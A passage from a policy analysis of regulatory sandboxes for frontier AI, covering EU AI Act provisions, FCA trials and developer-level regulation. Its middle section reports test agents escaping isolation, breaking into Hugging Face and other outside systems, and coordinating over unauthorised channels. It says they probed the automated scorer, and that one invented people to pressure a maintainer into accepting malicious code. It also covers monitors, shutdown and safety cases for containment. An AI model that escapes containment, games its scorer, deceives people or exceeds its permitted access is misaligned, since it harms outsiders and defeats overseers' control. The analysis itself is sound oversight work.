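This boundary should also cover time and computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that recent models reliably do better on many tasks when they have longer to work, so a tester cannot measure a model's capability once and treat it as fixed. In OpenAI's expert-led tests, Astra had web access and up to 64 subordinate agents, and needed 29 hours to break into a browser, so a test that stopped after a working day would have ended before the attack succeeded. The experts then found that this build of the browser lacked some of the usual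 protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release.

Capabilities can also arise from combining models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with one model that is a highly skilled agent but has no secret knowledge about biological weapons, and a second that is much weaker but has that knowledge. Regulators could find each model acceptable in a separate trial, even though the two would be dangerous together.

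### Limits on version

Every trial has to cover a specified model. Fixing the version lets the regulator attribute the results to that version, but they start to go out of date as soon as the developer changes the model. NHS England faced this problem as a customer when it replaced one Claude model with another. It could rerun its tests for a single task, but no comparable set of tests covers everything a general-purpose model might do.

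A model's behaviour can change substantially between minor versions. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports an Anthropic assessment that found severely harmful actions in about 80% of simulation runs with Mythos 5 and about 30% with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour, but a regulator that had studied the first version would have needed to look again at the second. AISI tested Mythos 5 before release but did not get the opportunity to do so with 5.1.

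A sandbox could require a new trial for each new model, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that no definition of a new model works well. Developers make new models by training old ones further, combining them, or surrounding them with additional software. A strict definition would trigger a trial for every minor adjustment, while a loose one could miss the adjustment that matters. For example, on 29 September, within a month of Astra's release, OpenAI updated the model's system card to cover "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. A rule about model versions might have treated this as no change, even though an agent that runs continuously creates different risks from a chatbot that responds only when prompted.

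### Harms that appear only at scale

A small trial would miss some harms even if it had no other limits, because they arise from many people or firms using the same model at once. Correlated errors are the clearest example. Suppose five lenders each use software that wrongly rejects one creditworthy applicant in ten. If the lenders use different software whose errors are independent, about one creditworthy applicant in 100,000 will get no loan from any of them. If they all use one model that misjudges the same people every time, one in ten will get no loan.

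A sandbox trial at one lender would show a 10% error rate in both situations. The harm depends on what the other lenders use, which the trial does not cover. Adding applicants would make the 10% estimate more precise but would not measure the correlation.

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a similar danger from attacks. Once hundreds of millions of people and businesses depend on a system, an attacker who finds one weakness can exploit it in many places. The weakness might be a jailbreak, or a way to hide instructions in a web page that an AI agent will read and follow. The danger exists even if the model isn't capable of catastrophic harm. A trial with 1,000 users is a poor guide to this danger because few attackers would bother with so small a target, so the method of attack might not exist until the product is popular.

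In Project Glasswing, volume had a milder effect. Finding one flaw helps the people who maintain the software, but after the project's partners had found thousands, Anthropic reported that the bottleneck in cybersecurity had become verifying, disclosing and repairing them. A trial with one partner might have shown that the model was good at finding flaws without showing that maintainers could not keep up.

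Regulators would need different evidence for these harms, such as how many lenders use each model and whether their errors coincide. Some of it could come from sources other than a product trial, such as a market-wide survey or the developer, which can observe at least part of how its customers use its model.

### The developer as the unit of regulation

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that frontier regulation apply to the companies that develop the most powerful systems, because it is hard to set clear boundaries around either models or uses. Their sample rule would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They want this to be the main approach but accept that some rules about models and uses will remain.

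One argument for regulating companies rather than models is that companies change more slowly. A 2024 California bill, vetoed by the governor, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with fewer operations than that. The AI Act's threshold is lower, at 10^25 operations, but it also uses training compute as a proxy. A company budget threshold of a billion dollars is easier for a non-specialist to verify, and it spares start-ups.

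The other part concerns risks that do not come from any one model. A foreign government might steal a developer's secret training method, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. The company might quietly abolish an internal check, or use a powerful model for its own purposes without releasing it. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare the AI industry with banking, where a failure in a firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. Drugs are different, since what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory seldom makes that pill more dangerous.

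Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a developer could split its spending among several companies to stay under the threshold, but courts and bank regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, and with so few firms at the frontier, evasion would be easy to notice. The second is that dangerous capabilities might spread to developers well behind the frontier, whose spending would never reach the threshold. They admit that they have no very good solution to this. Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. If that is right, rules for the largest developers would cover an important part of the risk only briefly, because the same capabilities would soon be available elsewhere.

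Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss the reach of a statute, not sandboxes, but their reasoning suggests that a sandbox for frontier AI should admit a developer instead of a model. The sandbox plan would then cover how the company tests its models, decides to release them, watches for misuse and protects its secrets. The regulator could follow several versions without arguing about which were new, and could ask for usage data that might reveal correlated errors.

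A sandbox that covered a whole company would hardly be a trial. The company would keep developing new work instead of leaving after six months, as a product can, and a regulator that stayed with it would be closer to a bank's permanent supervisor. Any enforcement relief would also be much harder to contain than relief for a single product.

A sandbox could have a narrower scope if it covered a single release decision. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention, without endorsing it, a possible legal duty to disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a serious additional risk, whether the developer calls the result a new model, an update or a new product. A sandbox could open when a developer made such a decision and close on a fixed date after the release. That would restore a beginning and an end to the trial, and it could cover a case like OpenAI's always-on agents,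 a new product built on an existing model.

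## Does harm from a frontier model stay inside the test?

A sandbox that began only when a developer decided to release a model would miss any earlier harm. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Within weeks, Anthropic and AISI found that models in their own tests had also acted against outside organisations. These tests put people at risk who had not agreed to take part. This casts doubt on regulators' reason for capping the size of sandbox trials, which is that a small test is safer than a full launch.

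### How the tests reached outside systems

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had isolated them from the internet and, to measure their full ability, switched off some of the safeguards in its commercial products. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents got past the isolation on 8 July, as others had done in May. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's service, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused an account and a piece of software belonging to customers of two other companies.

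Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. METR took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, and METR had to rely for much of the analysis on AI agents that it says are often unreliable. METR did not check OpenAI's account or how the company handled the incident.

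OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. This happened because a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the test environment had left the internet connection open, although Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The models mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems.

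Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the risk was concentrated in a few badly designed tests. Four of the six came from a single exercise, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Somebody checking the set-up could have found the risk without running any of the tests, let alone a very large number of them.

AISI, by contrast, deliberately allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it. It also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project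 and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

AISI's test also contained mistakes. In some runs, the instructions led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope. That does not fully explain the behaviour, which also occurred in runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the challenge properly. The main cause was AISI's judgment that open internet access was an acceptable risk, which it admits it was too slow to revisit as models improved. Stronger barriers would have helped OpenAI, whose models overcame the existing ones, while Anthropic mainly needed to check that a connection it believed was closed actually was.

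### Why a test can be riskier than a release

All three testers ran models with fewer safeguards than customers get. This was reasonable because safeguards can fail, and testing with them on may not reveal what the model can do without them. But it also made the tested versions more dangerous in one respect than the released ones. OpenAI concludes that the guardrails in its products would have detected the attack on Hugging Face as unsafe, and Anthropic concludes that its usual safeguards would have blocked what its models did. Both companies are assessing their own products, but their conclusions are plausible because the missing safeguards included filters for this kind of activity.

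Keeping a test small also limits harm less when the product is an agent that can act on the internet. The FCA's cap on customers, such as the 1,000-user limit on Bud's sandbox trial, works because each additional customer adds a little to the possible loss. But in one of Anthropic's tests, a single run scanned roughly 9,000 outside targets before the model broke into one of them.

Close supervision could make up for this, but the testers were slow to notice or to act. According to OpenAI's records, agents were communicating through unauthorised channels in May. A security alert led staff to the evaluation on 27 June, but the people on call advised that it did not need to stop. OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline on 5 July and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, the day before agents reached the internet again. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI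 did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July.

Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, but Anthropic didn't find it until late July. By the end of that month it had managed to contact two victims, and neither had noticed anything. AISI did better, stopping its tests within an hour of the alert on 28 July. However, the agents had been active since 25 July, and the alert came from general security monitoring, not from anyone watching the test.

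AISI replies that its tests are meant to uncover such behaviour, and that people can now deal with it before developers deploy more capable models widely. This is a strong argument for testing, because the first evidence might otherwise have come from a criminal's use of a model. The tests mainly benefited later releases, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale with its full safeguards, and the public had been able to use Fable 5, the safeguarded version of Mythos, in June.

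Testing worked better in September, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor and too ready to go ahead without the user's permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Because tests can catch such problems before release, the July incidents are a reason to contain tests better rather than skip them.

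### Pauses and safety cases

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, reports that the incidents led to a temporary halt in training. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic said it had decided on a separate six-week delay in training new advanced models independently of any security incident.

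OpenAI stopped work on the research model and its derivatives on 25 July. It also paused reinforcement learning (training a model on scores for its attempts at tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published that day. Under the company's new rules, staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

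These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, a research model in training got limited internet access through a gap in the network controls. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI already knew of the danger and had spent weeks strengthening its barriers, so this episode is better evidence than the July breach of how hard containment is.

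On 28 September, OpenAI called for developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. Unlike an ordinary test report, which lists results, a safety case has to explain why the results justify going ahead.

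A developer might argue that no agent in a test can harm an outside system because the agents have no route to the internet, a monitor would quickly detect one that found a route, and staff could stop it before it did damage. Each part of this argument needs its own evidence, such as the results of attempts to break out, records of how many planted violations the monitor caught, and timed shutdown drills. A reviewer can then see which part is weakest and whether a single fault could defeat all three.

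OpenAI's guidelines address much of this. They include removing faulty tasks from training data, attacking the test environment to find its gaps, monitoring agents live and keeping tamper-proof records, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Several senior managers would review the safety case for a training run, and each could veto the run, as IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports. But the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of models inside the company or by customers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The blogger thezvi doubts that the guidelines would be enough but considers them far ahead of current practice.

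By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier models should be trained without live internet access, and that developers should not rely on isolation alone. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that at the end of the month the company proposed that all developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open who would enforce such limits and what part governments would play.

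### Containment as a condition of entry

In the FCA's sandbox, a firm can tell its test customers about the risks and promise to compensate them. But a developer can't ask for the consent of everyone its agents might reach. Hugging Face and the maintainer who refused the malicious code could not have consented, because nobody knew beforehand that a test would affect them. Who should pay for outsiders' losses is a question of liability relief, but preventing those losses means keeping the test away from them. A regulator should therefore require a safety case for containment before it signs the sandbox plan.

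The regulator or an independent reviewer should assess that case. Giving managers a veto is useful inside a company, but they also have an interest in the run going ahead, and in June OpenAI's own staff saw no need to stop the evaluation. The plan should also specify which events stop the trial automatically and who outside the company is told about them. One rule could be that any unauthorised attempt to leave the test environment suspends the trial until the reviewer agrees to restart it. That rule could have halted OpenAI's work in May, two months before the breach.

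Developers test a model to find out what it can do, but they need some idea of that beforehand to build adequate barriers. OpenAI designed its original controls around its understanding of the threat at the time, and its models turned out to be more capable than it had assumed. A containment case should therefore assume a more capable model than earlier tests suggest, and include evidence from attempts to break out. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models attack its test environment continuously. The case must also allow for some failures, as in September, and show that staff could cut the model off quickly. According to IT之家, OpenAI has a system that can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. In July, such a system would not have helped until somebody realised there was a reason to use it.

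Strict containment makes a trial less realistic, which weakens a sandbox's main attraction, contact with a real market. AISI wants to preserve realism through fine-grained network controls and will now require a positive reason for internet access. A regulator could similarly split the trial into two stages, with the developer testing the model without safeguards only in isolation and giving real users access only with full safeguards in place. Neither stage would show exactly how a model without safeguards behaves in the outside world, but outsiders have the most reason to object to that experiment.

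### The AI Act's reach over internal models

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models largely do not cover models that a company never puts on sale. Critics often say the duties also largely exclude testing before a model reaches the market, but this is overstated for models that are later sold.

Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. A laboratory evaluation that reaches the internet by accident does not fit that definition well. Under the Act's preamble, the duties for models also should not apply when a developer uses its own model purely internally, provided that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not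 affect people's rights.

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from its development as well as its sale or use. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the computing threshold, and it may learn this before training ends. If a model is on the European market or on its way there, it would be hard to argue that dangerous behaviour during testing falls outside the AI Office's remit.

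OpenAI's duties may differ for the two models in the July breach. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial product, so if OpenAI offered it in Europe as a model with systemic risk, the company's duties could extend to what had happened in testing. The research model was comparable in scale and did more of the damage, but the same duties probably would not apply to it because OpenAI never planned to sell it.

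OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance policy for both the AI Act and California's law on frontier AI, reflects this division. It applies its systemic-risk processes to externally deployed models, and to internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. That exception could have covered the July breach, but it is closer to the California law, which expressly mentions internal use, than to anything in the AI Act. OpenAI's voluntary rules had a similar gap. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during development only once a model reached the Critical level, while a model one level below needed them before deployment.

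## Does the EU AI Act admit general-purpose models to its sandboxes?

The AI Act's sandboxes are for testing AI systems, and on the most natural reading a general-purpose model can enter one only as part of a system, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool. Which regulator runs the trial depends mainly on whether the same company developed both the model and the system. If so, the trial normally belongs in a European sandbox that the AI Office may set up but doesn't have to.

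The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act to simplify it, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). It gave member states an extra year, until 2 August 2027, to have at least one sandbox in operation. A state can run its own, share one with other states or join an existing one that gives it equivalent coverage. The original deadline had become hard to meet. Four months before it, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) noted that the Commission still had not adopted the detailed rules.

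### Why the word "system" matters

Article 3(55) of the EU AI Act defines an AI regulatory sandbox as a controlled framework in which providers of AI systems can develop, train, validate and test "an innovative AI system". Article 57(5) likewise provides for trials of innovative AI systems before they go on the market or into service. Article 58 opens sandboxes to any provider "of an AI system" that meets the criteria.

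The AI Act's sandbox provisions cover providers of AI systems, and the thing being tested must also be a system. The doubt about general-purpose models comes from the word "provider", which the Act defines more broadly. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, includes the definition in Article 3(3). A provider is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model and puts it on the market under their own name. OpenAI is therefore the provider of both ChatGPT and the model underneath it, and the definition alone could suggest that it may bring either one to a sandbox.

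The omission of models looks deliberate, because the drafters named models elsewhere when they meant to include them. The exclusion for testing before market release covers "AI systems or AI models", as does the definition of placing on the market. In 2026, when general-purpose models were already central to the debate, EU legislators added the European sandbox to Article 57 and again referred only to AI systems.

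The sandbox plan for a hiring tool can start from the tool's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider specifies for an AI system, including the context and conditions of use. This definition does not cover models. The Act's sandboxes therefore still depend on a known use, as the FCA's trials did.

The wording also affects what a participant can do with the results. Under Article 57(7), the regulator must write an exit report and, if the participant asks, provide written proof of the activities it successfully carried out in the sandbox. The participant can use these documents in a conformity assessment, which shows that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, and can present them to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on sale. A model with systemic risk has separate duties and no conformity assessment, so even if a regulator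 did test a model on its own, Article 57(7) would give the exit report little legal use.

In practice the line between systems and models is less strict, because a system contains its model. A regulator and a developer could agree to examine how a chatbot responds to requests for malicious software, and would learn a good deal about its model. But the results would apply only to the model as used with that chatbot's filters and tools.

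### The sandbox that the AI Office may open

Article 57(3a), which the Omnibus added, allows the AI Office to establish a sandbox at Union level for "AI systems covered by Article 75(1)". Article 75(1) lists the systems for which the AI Office alone supervises and enforces the Act. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 75*, there are two groups:

- AI systems based on a general-purpose model, where the same provider developed the model and the system, or where the two providers belong to the same undertaking (roughly, the same corporate group)
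- AI systems that constitute, or are integrated into, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services

The first group has four exceptions: systems related to products under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices; systems for critical infrastructure; systems for the administration of justice; and some systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. A frontier developer that turned its own model into a medical device would therefore deal with national authorities for that device and with the AI Office for its ordinary chatbot.

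Because the rule covers whole corporate groups, a company can't change its supervisor by having one subsidiary train the model and another sell the chatbot. But the rule can put technically similar products under different supervisors. The AI Office supervises ChatGPT because OpenAI made both the model and the chatbot. On this reading, national authorities would supervise a product like the Copilot that NTNU tested, which Microsoft built on OpenAI's models, unless Microsoft's ties to OpenAI made the two companies a single undertaking.

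The AI Office's exclusive powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. The adopted article sets no opening date for the Office's sandbox, and the deadline of 2 August 2027 binds only the member states. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, its January 2026 description of the original proposal, the law firm CMS expected the AI Office to run the sandbox from 2028. That is still a reasonable guess, but the AI Office would break no rule by opening the sandbox later or not at all.

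If it does open one, it must give priority to SMEs and small mid-caps. A small mid-cap is too big to be an SME but employs fewer than 750 people and has either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This priority is a poor match for the systems the sandbox covers, because a small company that builds on somebody else's model normally falls outside Article 75(1). The main beneficiaries would be small companies that train their own general-purpose model and sell a product based on it, and those whose product is part of a very large platform. Frontier developers could still apply.

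### The rules adopted in November 2026

The Commission consulted on a draft of the detailed rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), in December 2025. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, commented in March 2026 and described the aim as common rules for every sandbox under Article 57 (EDPS, 2026). The Commission adopted the final version, Implementing Regulation 2026/2487, on 10 November 2026, more than three months after the Act's original deadline for national sandboxes to be running. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), an entry on a Norwegian website about EU law, reproduces the preamble, which explains the purpose of the rules.

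To be eligible, an applicant must show that its system is not yet on the market or has changed so substantially that it needs a new assessment, according to the Greek news report Newmoney's *ΕΕ*. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change to an AI system that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its assessed purpose. This definition suits a hiring tool, but an ordinary chatbot is not high-risk and never had such an assessment. If the new rules use the Act's definition, it is unclear whether replacing the underlying model would make an existing chatbot eligible again.

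A developer could also lose its eligibility by releasing a product to a few customers. Under the Act, a developer places a system on the EU market when it first supplies the system for use there as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A commercial release to selected European partners, like Anthropic's Project Glasswing, would probably count. The developer would have to apply to the sandbox before such a release and could not treat the release as the first stage of the trial.

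Eligible applicants then compete for places. According to the preamble, authorities should consider a project's regulatory and practical problems, its potential for regulatory learning, its public benefit and how innovative the system is. They may also consider how mature the proposal is and how many applicants they can handle. A new application of existing technology can count as innovative, so a product does not need a new model to qualify. But the preamble describes regulatory learning largely in terms of a "specific sector", and it is harder to assess what an authority would learn from a model with uses in every sector than from a recruitment tool.

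Leaving the sandbox does not give a company approval to sell its system, or a presumption of conformity, which would require authorities to assume the system is lawful until someone shows otherwise. However, authorities and outside assessors must take the exit report positively into account and use it to speed up the assessment "to a reasonable extent".

The Omnibus became law between the draft and the final version, so the final rules use the new deadline and also apply to the Union-level sandbox, with its additional priority for small mid-caps. The draft already gave SMEs priority, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*.

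### A start-up's hiring tool

Suppose a start-up in the EU builds a tool that ranks job applicants, using a model rented from an American developer. The start-up is the provider of the system, and the developer, a separate company, is the provider of the model. The AI Office therefore has no exclusive competence under the first group in Article 75(1), and the start-up can apply to a national sandbox. The answer would change if the tool were part of a very large online platform, because the second group would put it under the AI Office.

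The timetable is tight. Mondaq reports that the high-risk duties for employment tools start on 2 December 2027, which is four months after the deadline for national sandboxes. An authority has up to three months to decide on an application, so if a state opened its sandbox on the last permitted day and the start-up applied at once, it might not get an answer until 2 November. That would leave one month for the trial before the duties start. The start-up could continue the trial after that, but it could not sell the tool in the meantime without meeting the requirements. The preamble to the November rules encourages pilot projects before the formal system is ready, which would give some companies more time.

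Like NHS England and NTNU, the start-up would know little about the model it depends on. The Act allows companies to apply in partnership with "other relevant third parties", which could include the model's developer, but the developer is free to refuse. Under Article 75(3), a market surveillance authority can ask the AI Office for help if it cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model. The AI Office must then supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. But a voluntary trial is probably not an investigation under this article, so the regulator running the sandbox may not be able to use this power.

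Information may also travel slowly from the sandbox to the AI Office. Article 57 lets the Commission read an exit report only with the participant's agreement. The national authority must tell the AI Office if it suspends a trial, and must send an annual report that covers incidents and lessons learned. The AI Office could therefore hear about a serious fault in a model it supervises, but perhaps months later and without the details in the exit report.

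### A frontier developer's own chatbot

A chatbot falls under Article 75(1) if its developer also made the underlying model, so Article 57(3a) would open the Union-level sandbox to it once the AI Office establishes one. The Act is less clear on whether the developer could use a national sandbox in the meantime.

National sandboxes seem to exclude systems under the AI Office's exclusive supervision. Article 57(3a) preserves the member states' power to run sandboxes "for AI systems under their supervision", which implies that systems supervised only by the AI Office belong elsewhere. A national authority would also have little to offer, because it could not enforce the Act against the chatbot and nothing in Article 57 makes its guidance binding on the AI Office. However, Article 57(1) does not expressly limit national sandboxes to systems under national supervision, and the preamble to the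 November rules supports access for any provider within the Act's scope that meets the conditions. If national sandboxes do exclude these systems, the largest developers have no AI Act sandbox for their main consumer products until the AI Office opens one. A national data protection authority could still examine a chatbot in a sandbox under data protection law, as Norway's did with Copilot, because the Act leaves other sandboxes unaffected.

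The scope of a trial of the chatbot is also open to interpretation. The Act's duties for an ordinary chatbot are mostly about transparency, such as telling users that they are dealing with an AI. A trial limited to those duties would have little to do with the risks of frontier models. But under Article 57(6), the authority is meant to help identify risks, including those to health and safety, and to consider how well the mitigation measures work in relation to the Act's obligations. Those obligations include the duties for models, which the AI Office also supervises. The AI Office could therefore argue for a wider trial that examined both the chatbot and the developer's management of the model's systemic risks.

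The Omnibus gave the AI Office some support for demanding strict conditions. Article 57(5) now requires trials to have "appropriate safeguards", a phrase that was not in the 2024 version. After the breaches of July 2026, the AI Office could reasonably decide that safeguards for an agent with internet access are not appropriate unless the developer has shown that it can contain the agent, although the provision does not mention safety cases or containment.

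### The bare model

On its plain wording, the Act offers no sandbox to a developer that provides only a model, through a programming interface that other companies use to build their own products. National sandboxes are for testing AI systems. The Union-level sandbox is for testing the systems covered by Article 75(1), which are based on general-purpose models but are not the models themselves.

The best argument against this conclusion is that the preamble supports access for any provider within the scope of the Act, which includes developers of general-purpose models. Admitting them would also help regulators learn from evidence, one of the official aims of the sandboxes. But a preamble cannot override the articles, and an implementing regulation cannot extend the Act it implements. The same sentence of the preamble also requires applicants to meet the conditions for entry, which concern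 AI systems. The Commission more plausibly wanted to admit every kind of company than every kind of product. A developer that disagreed could apply and, if rejected, appeal the decision on its eligibility under the November rules. Until a court decides such a case, the exclusion of bare models remains a strong interpretation rather than settled law.

A developer could try to get around the exclusion by adding a simple chat interface to the model and entering the result as a system. The application would go to the AI Office, because the model and the system would come from the same provider. The selection criteria also cover novelty in the underlying technology, which would help if the AI Office objected that the interface was not innovative. The larger problem is that the exit report would describe the model only as used through that interface, so a company that built a hiring tool on the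 same model would still have to show that its own tool complied.

The developer could instead join several customers' applications as a partner. One national sandbox might test a recruitment tool and another a tutoring program, both based on the same model, and the developer would see how the model failed in each. This would be less artificial, and the findings might reach someone who could change the model. But each sandbox plan would still concern one customer's system, and no authority would be responsible for drawing conclusions about the model from their combined results.

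Governments could also write wider rules for their own sandboxes, as Spain did in 2023. One legal commentary describes Spain's legislation as open to the models that general-purpose systems are built on. But such a national scheme could not change the Act's duties for models or bind the AI Office, which enforces those duties.

The Act largely does not regulate laboratory testing, so a developer can test its model there without a sandbox. The Commission also has a separate power to evaluate models. A sandbox could have given the developer a formal way to agree a trial with the AI Office before release, and a written record of what both sides learned. The Act provides this for a chatbot, at the AI Office's discretion, but not for the model the chatbot runs on.

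## Why do start-ups rather than frontier developers enter sandboxes?

The AI Act's sandboxes exclude models on their own. A frontier developer could still bring a chatbot or another finished product to a sandbox somewhere in the world, but few seem to want to. Start-ups can gain legal guidance and investors' confidence from a trial, while frontier developers need these less and have more to lose from disclosure and delay. Frontier developers appear in sandboxes mainly as suppliers of tools to the companies that regulators are supervising.

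### Who takes part

The Datasphere Initiative's *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026), a think tank's survey of how companies use these schemes, counts 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries. It classes 49 as regulatory, 23 as operational (providing data, software or computing power for technical tests) and 18 as a combination of the two. The Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes for AI* (2025) found only 31 national AI sandboxes in January 2025, but most of the increase comes from a change in what the think tank counts. The newer list includes schemes that test AI alongside other technologies, and 69 of its 90 sandboxes had opened by the end of 2024.

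These figures count schemes rather than the firms in them. Most participants in the FCA's sandbox have been start-ups and other small or medium-sized firms, but large companies have taken part too, including HSBC and Lloyds in the first cohort. Barclays and Nationwide joined the third, Barclays with a tool that tracks changes to the FCA's rulebook, according to Financial Reporter's *Barclays and Nationwide join next round of FCA's sandbox*. Size alone therefore does not keep a company out. The FCA already supervises these banks, so it probably learns little about them from a trial that it could not learn otherwise.

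Meta, which trains its own general-purpose models, is the clearest case of a frontier developer entering a sandbox. It joined a privacy sandbox run by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority to test a method for measuring the effect of online advertising. Meta wanted to know whether the maker of a browser or phone would count as collecting, using or disclosing personal data when the method produced its reports, and whether the law required extra safeguards. TikTok and Mastercard also ran tests in the sandbox. The regulator would have learned nothing from Meta's trial about the risks of a language model.

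Anthropic is a supplier to the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox. It gives firms in the second cohort access to its Claude products, including a coding tool, according to Financial Planning Today's *FCA signs deal with Anthropic to boost sandbox AI support*. The cohort has 21 organisations, including Scottish Widows and the Money Advice Trust. Amazon, which also makes general-purpose models, is the partner of another participant, Ubyx. The chipmaker Nvidia supplies computing power to the same sandbox and to one in Malaysia.

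Supplying a sandbox is commercially attractive. The Datasphere Initiative observes that technology companies' own test environments, such as Google's AI Studio, encourage users to build on the companies' products and keep using them. Free access to Claude could have the same effect on the FCA's participants. The supplier also avoids most of the scrutiny, because the trial examines what the participants build.

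None of these companies entered its own general-purpose model, or a chatbot built on one, for testing. A frontier developer could still have done so, since lists of participants are incomplete. The FCA, for example, names a firm only once the firm begins testing.

Start-ups compete for places. The FCA accepted 166 of the 501 applications to its first seven cohorts, about a third, according to figures it released under freedom of information law (FCA, 2026). Applications rose from 52 in the year to March 2025 to 142 the following year. The FCA had accepted 14 of those 142 when it compiled the figures, though some may still have been awaiting a decision.

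### What admission is worth to a start-up

The FCA reported in 2017 that at least 40% of the firms that completed tests in its first cohort received investment during or soon after the trial. That figure cannot show how many would have found investors without the sandbox. To address this, *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) compares participants with similar firms that were outside the sandbox at the time.

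They collected funding records from 2014 to mid-2019 for firms in the FCA's first five cohorts. Removing firms with missing data and those that belonged to large or listed companies left a sample of 56. They first compared firms that had already entered with firms that would enter later. Since the FCA selected both groups, its ability to spot promising firms is less likely to explain the difference. They then compared 54 of the participants with 158 financial technology firms that never entered but were matched on age, industry, location and the gender of the chief executive.

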